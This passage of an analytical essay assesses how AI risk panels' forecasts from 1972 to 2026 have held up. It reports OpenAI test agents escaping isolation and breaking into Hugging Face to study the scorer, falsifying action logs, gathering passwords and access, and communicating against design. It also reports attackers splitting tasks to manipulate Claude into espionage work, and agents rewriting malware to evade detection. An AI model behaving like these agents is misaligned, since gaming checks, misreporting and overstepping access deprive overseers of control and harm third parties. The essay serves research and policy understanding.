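Michie had struggled to interest his colleagues in a follow-up study in 1973, but the letter's organisers had a donor ready and a list of topics that researchers could turn into grant applications. The AAAI panel's chairs had recommended some of the same work on verification without naming a funder. The efforts differed mainly in their arrangements for funding and applications, though a rich donor might have been harder to find in 2009, before deep learning's successes.

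Seven million dollars was still a small sum beside what companies were spending to make AI more capable.

### The Asilomar principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its next conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Beforehand, the organisers gathered existing reports on AI's benefits and dangers, reduced many overlapping proposals to a draft list, and sent it to invitees, who suggested changes. At the conference, small groups argued over the wording of individual principles, and the organisers then surveyed everyone on the revised versions. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of respondents supported.

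Under that rule, any eleven of a hundred voters could remove a principle, so the principles that survived were likely to be ones that people with opposing views could accept. One principle is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities, because there is no consensus. A researcher who expects superintelligence in ten years can accept that, and so can one who thinks it will never arrive but admits that others disagree.

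Five principles are about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about longer-term issues. The last group is much less reassuring than the AAAI panel's interim report. Under two of these principles, people must plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and systems that improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures. The 90 per cent support came from the organisers' guests, so it does not show what share of AI researchers would have agreed.

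The Asilomar principles were not binding. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but there is no test for what counts as cutting corners and nobody to investigate complaints. The principle on self-improving machines does not define a strict measure. The principles came with neither a list of precautions like the biologists' nor a funder that could withdraw grants, so a company that endorsed them faced no financial penalty for ignoring them.

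California's legislature passed a resolution in support of the principles in 2018. That gave them some official standing but created no duties for developers.

### Newer panels

AAAI convened another presidential panel, this time on the future of AI research, led by its president, Francesca Rossi. About two dozen researchers wrote chapters on seventeen topics, published in March 2025. They included one on safety and ethics and another on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Because the panel's subject was research, it was not specifically required to consider whether people might lose control of machines.

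The 2025 report handled disagreement clearly better than the interim report of 2009, which gave no numbers. The panel surveyed the AI community, and 475 people replied. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 70 per cent opposed halting research on such intelligence until people could fully control it. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not match opinion in the field, but they at least show that a substantial minority disagreed.

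The International AI Safety Report has a different origin, which *International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiggin, traces to the governments' AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in 2026. Independent experts wrote it, and advisers nominated by governments and international bodies commented on drafts, though Wiggin describes it as the work of an international advisory panel. More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

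They reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging, and how people might manage them. They did not recommend policies, and where experts disagreed, such as on the likelihood of loss of control, they described the competing views. This suits a text written for many governments, because ministers who oppose regulation and those who favour it can both accept a statement of the evidence, but it gives them no advice on what to do.

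| Assessment | Who asked for it | Who took part | Method | Disagreement | Main addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | AAAI's president | 25 people, nearly all AI researchers | Remote discussion, then a weekend meeting | Phrases such as "some panelists" | AI researchers |
| AI100 | Its standing committee | 17 people in 2016, 12 in 2026 | A new panel every five years | One text for the whole panel | The public, companies, governments and researchers |
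| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | More than 100 invited guests | Surveys and small groups | Left out anything with less than 90% support | Anyone developing AI |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | AAAI's president | About two dozen researchers, plus 475 survey respondents | Chapters on 17 topics and a survey | Percentages from the survey | AI researchers |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments | More than 100 experts | Review of evidence | Describes competing views | Governments |

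The last row lists the only assessment requested by people who could also pass laws. Governments set up that report themselves, so it cannot be credited to the AAAI panel.

The United Nations has also created a forty-member body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers topics from agriculture to child safety. One heading describes AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, as a "governance step change". The panel's remit is even wider than that of the AAAI panel in 2008, but it will report regularly, so it does not have to settle every question in one report.

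AI100's 2026 panel wrote that the declarations from international meetings had neither legal force nor any effect as norms, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, which relays a Japanese newspaper's account. The panel thought that discussion had shifted from safety to economic benefits. It also thought that rules would be possible only if the United States and China cooperated, but that each treated AI as a race it had to win. The International AI Safety Report can give both governments the same evidence, but it has no power to make either one slow down first.

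## How well have the panels' judgements held up?

Most of the harms that researchers named in 1972 and 2009 have since happened in some form. The AAAI panel also judged an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control unlikely, and nothing has refuted either judgement yet. But both events look more plausible in 2026 than in 2009, and one of the panel's reported reasons for doubt no longer holds.

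| Year | Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Countries may compete ruthlessly over machine intelligence | Borne out | They do, though this was easy to guess |
| 1972 | Better techniques of detection and persuasion may help tyrants | Partly borne out | People have tried to use AI this way, with unknown success |
| 1972 | A machine may seek its reward by the wrong route | Partly borne out | AI systems cheat their scorers, which is not the same as controlling their designers |
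| 1972 | People may lose control of systems they cannot understand | Partly borne out | People don't fully understand AI systems but can still stop them |
| 2009 | Criminals and hostile governments might use AI in secret attacks | Borne out | Both have done so |
| 2009 | Machines that seem to care may cause ethical and psychological problems | Still undecided | The machines exist, but the panel predicted no particular effect |
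| 2009 | Large-scale loss of control is unlikely | Still undecided | Only smaller failures have happened |
| 2009 | An intelligence explosion is unlikely | Still undecided | AI speeds up AI research, but not enough so far |

None of the eight is plainly wrong, partly because their authors worded them so cautiously.

### How much credit does a correct warning deserve?

A vague warning is likely to come true whether or not its author knows anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vague warnings come true 95 per cent of the time when experts make them and 80 per cent of the time when other people do. A vague warning that comes true then raises the odds that its author is an expert by a factor of only about 1.2. If the figures for specific warnings are 50 and 5 per cent, a specific warning that comes true raises those odds tenfold.

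Powell credits the Villa Serbelloni group with "significant accuracy", citing, for example, programs that predict whether a convicted person will reoffend, which have partly replaced judges' own judgement. But she doesn't attribute this accuracy to technical expertise. The group worked mostly on symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. Researchers later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, which learn from examples, and the harms the group had predicted came about through methods it had not considered. Powell suggests instead that governments, armed forces and companies kept their influence over research, so almost any form of machine intelligence would have led to international competition and new kinds of surveillance.

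This explanation is convincing for competition and surveillance. It is less convincing for John McCarthy's machine with a reward button, because he based his argument on how such a machine would behave, regardless of who owned it.

The choice of statements also makes the panels' record look better than it was. Cordell Green's 1972 outline included the possibility that people would merge with computers into "mixed societies", but nobody quotes that as an example of foresight. A fair test would have required choosing the statements and defining success before anyone knew the results.

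### Competition and surveillance

The 1972 forecast that countries would compete over machine intelligence was correct, though it took little insight, since the United States and the Soviet Union were already competing over rockets and nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark summarises a paper by the policy institute RAND on how the United States can "secure geopolitical advantage" on the way to superintelligence. The paper recommends spending money now to keep several options open, because nobody knows which strategy is best. Neither source is neutral, because the first reports Anthropic's accusations against its competitors and Clark works for Anthropic.

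In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn of a more dangerous kind of competition, in which a state could use fast AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A rival that saw this coming might threaten or launch an attack to prevent it.

The best evidence on surveillance comes from Anthropic, which monitors how people use its model Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, and some had built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. According to The Next Web, the cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. They are closer to the 1972 group's fear of political megalomaniacs than to its fear that a democracy would become tyrannical.

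Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and an attempt to build a surveillance system doesn't show that the system worked. The safeguard also differed from the one the group considered in 1972, which was to have the state monitor access to large databases. Here a private company did the monitoring, and it can monitor only its own models.

The megalomaniac may yet become a bigger problem. A ruler who wants to seize power needs officials and soldiers to carry out his orders, and some may refuse. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needs.

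### McCarthy's reward button

McCarthy imagined a machine whose purpose was to make its designer press a reward button, and which might find it easier to control him than to please him. Developers now train many AI systems in a similar way, called reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any trick that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

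AI researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share. Many of the agents had been stuck, and instead of giving up they looked for other ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

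METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they thought the scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained successful falsifications, all small. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, and many agents already had the right one.

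This is close to what McCarthy described, since the agents worked on the judge instead of the task. But the judge was a program, so the incident does not show a machine controlling its designer.

McCarthy's reassurances have held up less well than his warning. He expected researchers to succeed by first working out what intelligence is, and thought that building a system that improves in ways people do not understand was a less promising route. Developers of the most capable systems have mostly succeeded through training, without a theory of intelligence. He also thought machines would want power only if somebody deliberately programmed them to. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. To do this, they needed only a goal that more access would help them reach, not a human-like desire for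 power.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

The 1972 group feared that people would lose control because they could not understand complex systems. That lack of understanding is now easy to demonstrate. METR's investigation had three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, another independent group. They had about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They could not read all of this in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

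Michie recommended research on "program-understanding programs" in 1973, and METR's investigators used something like them. People still lack a good reason to trust such a program's explanations. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

Michie also proposed auditing computer programs. METR's investigation was a kind of audit, but the company under examination set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admitted that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor with a legal right of access would not depend on companies' invitations.

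The other part of the fear, the loss of control, has not happened in the way Michie imagined with his city. OpenAI's agents were running in a company's tests, and OpenAI shut them down without cutting off anyone's water supply.

### Criminals and spies

In AAAI's interim report, the chairs said they knew of no malevolent use of AI as of 2009. Later events cannot contradict that statement, but they can test the chairs' forecast that attackers would use AI to study their victims for a long time and then strike in secret.

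Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers aimed at about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. They persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. The work was divided like this:

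1. People chose a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's computers and looked for weaknesses.
3. Claude wrote and tested a way in, and a person approved its use.
4. Claude collected passwords, and people decided whether to use them to go further.
5. Claude sorted the stolen data by value, and a person approved what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything.

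A case in Anthropic's 2026 report is even closer to what the AAAI panel imagined. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage broke into companies that run hotel WiFi. It combined guests' details with data from their phones and computers to find people connected with Ukraine. It also copied conversations from WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so the owners would not notice. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it.

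Criminals have done similar things for money, and not all of them are experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions one with only basic programming skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Most of these details come only from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The hotel case has some outside support, since Anthropic says Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026. Even with some doubt about individual cases, this was the AAAI panel's most successful warning. It was fairly specific, and it came with useful advice to start research on defences before there was evidence of attacks.

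The panel got one important detail wrong when it pictured viruses and worms that could learn and reason by themselves. In Anthropic's cases, a model that the company could monitor did the reasoning, even when the attackers had built their own malicious programs. The company can therefore close an attacker's account, which gives defenders an option they would not have against a self-contained virus. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse connected with hacking. A company can't cut off somebody who runs a freely published model on their own computer.

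### Machines that seem to care

The AAAI panel's chairs also asked about the consequences of machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing. The topic was well chosen, since chatbots that express sympathy and affection are now ordinary products. But the chairs did not predict how such machines would affect people, so their accuracy can't be assessed.

Anthropic's 2026 report mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. This is a real harm, but romance fraud is older than computers. It is much harder to find out whether people who confide in a machine end up lonelier or feel better cared for, and the answer may differ from person to person.

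### A contained incident is not a large-scale loss of control

The AAAI panel was sceptical about "large-scale" loss of control, so the Hugging Face incident is difficult to use as evidence against its judgement. OpenAI failed to direct its agents for several days, but it was able to stop them once it knew what they were doing.

OpenAI took too long to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company did not know about the attack while it was under way. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. The agents started breaking into Hugging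 Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. The company then began stopping the tests, and later locked away the model that had done most of the damage.

Norbert Wiener's factory owner took six months to notice the same problem. OpenAI noticed it about eight days after the break-in, but the agents of 2026 could do much more in that time than a bottle factory could.

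In a large-scale loss of control, people would be unable to stop the system even after noticing the problem. For example, agents might copy themselves onto computers in many countries, so switching off one company's machines would make little difference. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form such networks, but they present this as a future possibility and don't claim it happened in July.

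OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems about right. It had deliberately given the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have, so the incident is weak evidence of how those products behave. But OpenAI had also designed the tests to keep the agents isolated, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway.

After this incident, the panel's call for research on verifying what complex systems might do looks better than its advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

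### Is an intelligence explosion still unlikely?

Eric Horvitz, who commissioned the AAAI panel, and Sheila McIlraith, another of its 25 members, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper, which argues that governments should treat preparing for an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority. This doesn't necessarily mean the two were wrong in 2009, since AI had changed a great deal in between.

The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that AI itself causes, so that years of progress in AI take months or less. Some AAAI panel members had asked for a better definition, and this one is more useful than Good's because it includes a speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes a feedback loop from a self-sustaining acceleration. Computers help engineers design better computers, which is a feedback loop, and AI has had such loops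 for a long time. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Even fully automated research might not produce one.

AI does much more AI research than it used to. Anthropic's figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, put AI's share of the company's approved code at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Both figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. AI systems still cheat, misreport what they have done and fail at some tasks, including debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days.

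Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI does all the research, every doubling of its ability doubles the workforce, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
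|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress speeds up |

Researchers describe this balance with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, stays steady at 1, and speeds up above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

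Chan and colleagues accept that several things could hinder an explosion. The estimates of r rely on limited data and simplified models. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the available data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and in subjects such as biology AI may have to wait for slow experiments in the real world.

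Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It points to the time needed to get from one generation of AI to the next. In the last row of the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if nothing limited their speed. But training a new model can take three months or more. If each doubling needs a new model, the acceleration ends after about three years. AI would then keep doubling every three months, or grow sixteenfold each year, which is extremely fast but never infinite. The AAAI panel's members had also wanted researchers to distinguish classes of intelligence explosion, and whether the acceleration ends is an important difference between two of them.

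Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does not yet speed up research enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Some of these researchers work at OpenAI or Anthropic. They can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but their employers benefit when people believe AI is about to become far more powerful. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about the prospect of such an explosion for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

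None of this refutes the AAAI panel, whose interim report gave neither a probability nor a date. Even if the chance of an intelligence explosion has risen from 1 to 20 per cent, for example, it is still unlikely. The panel's reasons are easier to assess than its conclusion. New Scientist reported one of them in 2009, that no existing project seemed likely to lead to a self-improving system. The leading AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research, so anyone who still shares the panel's doubt needs a different reason, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.
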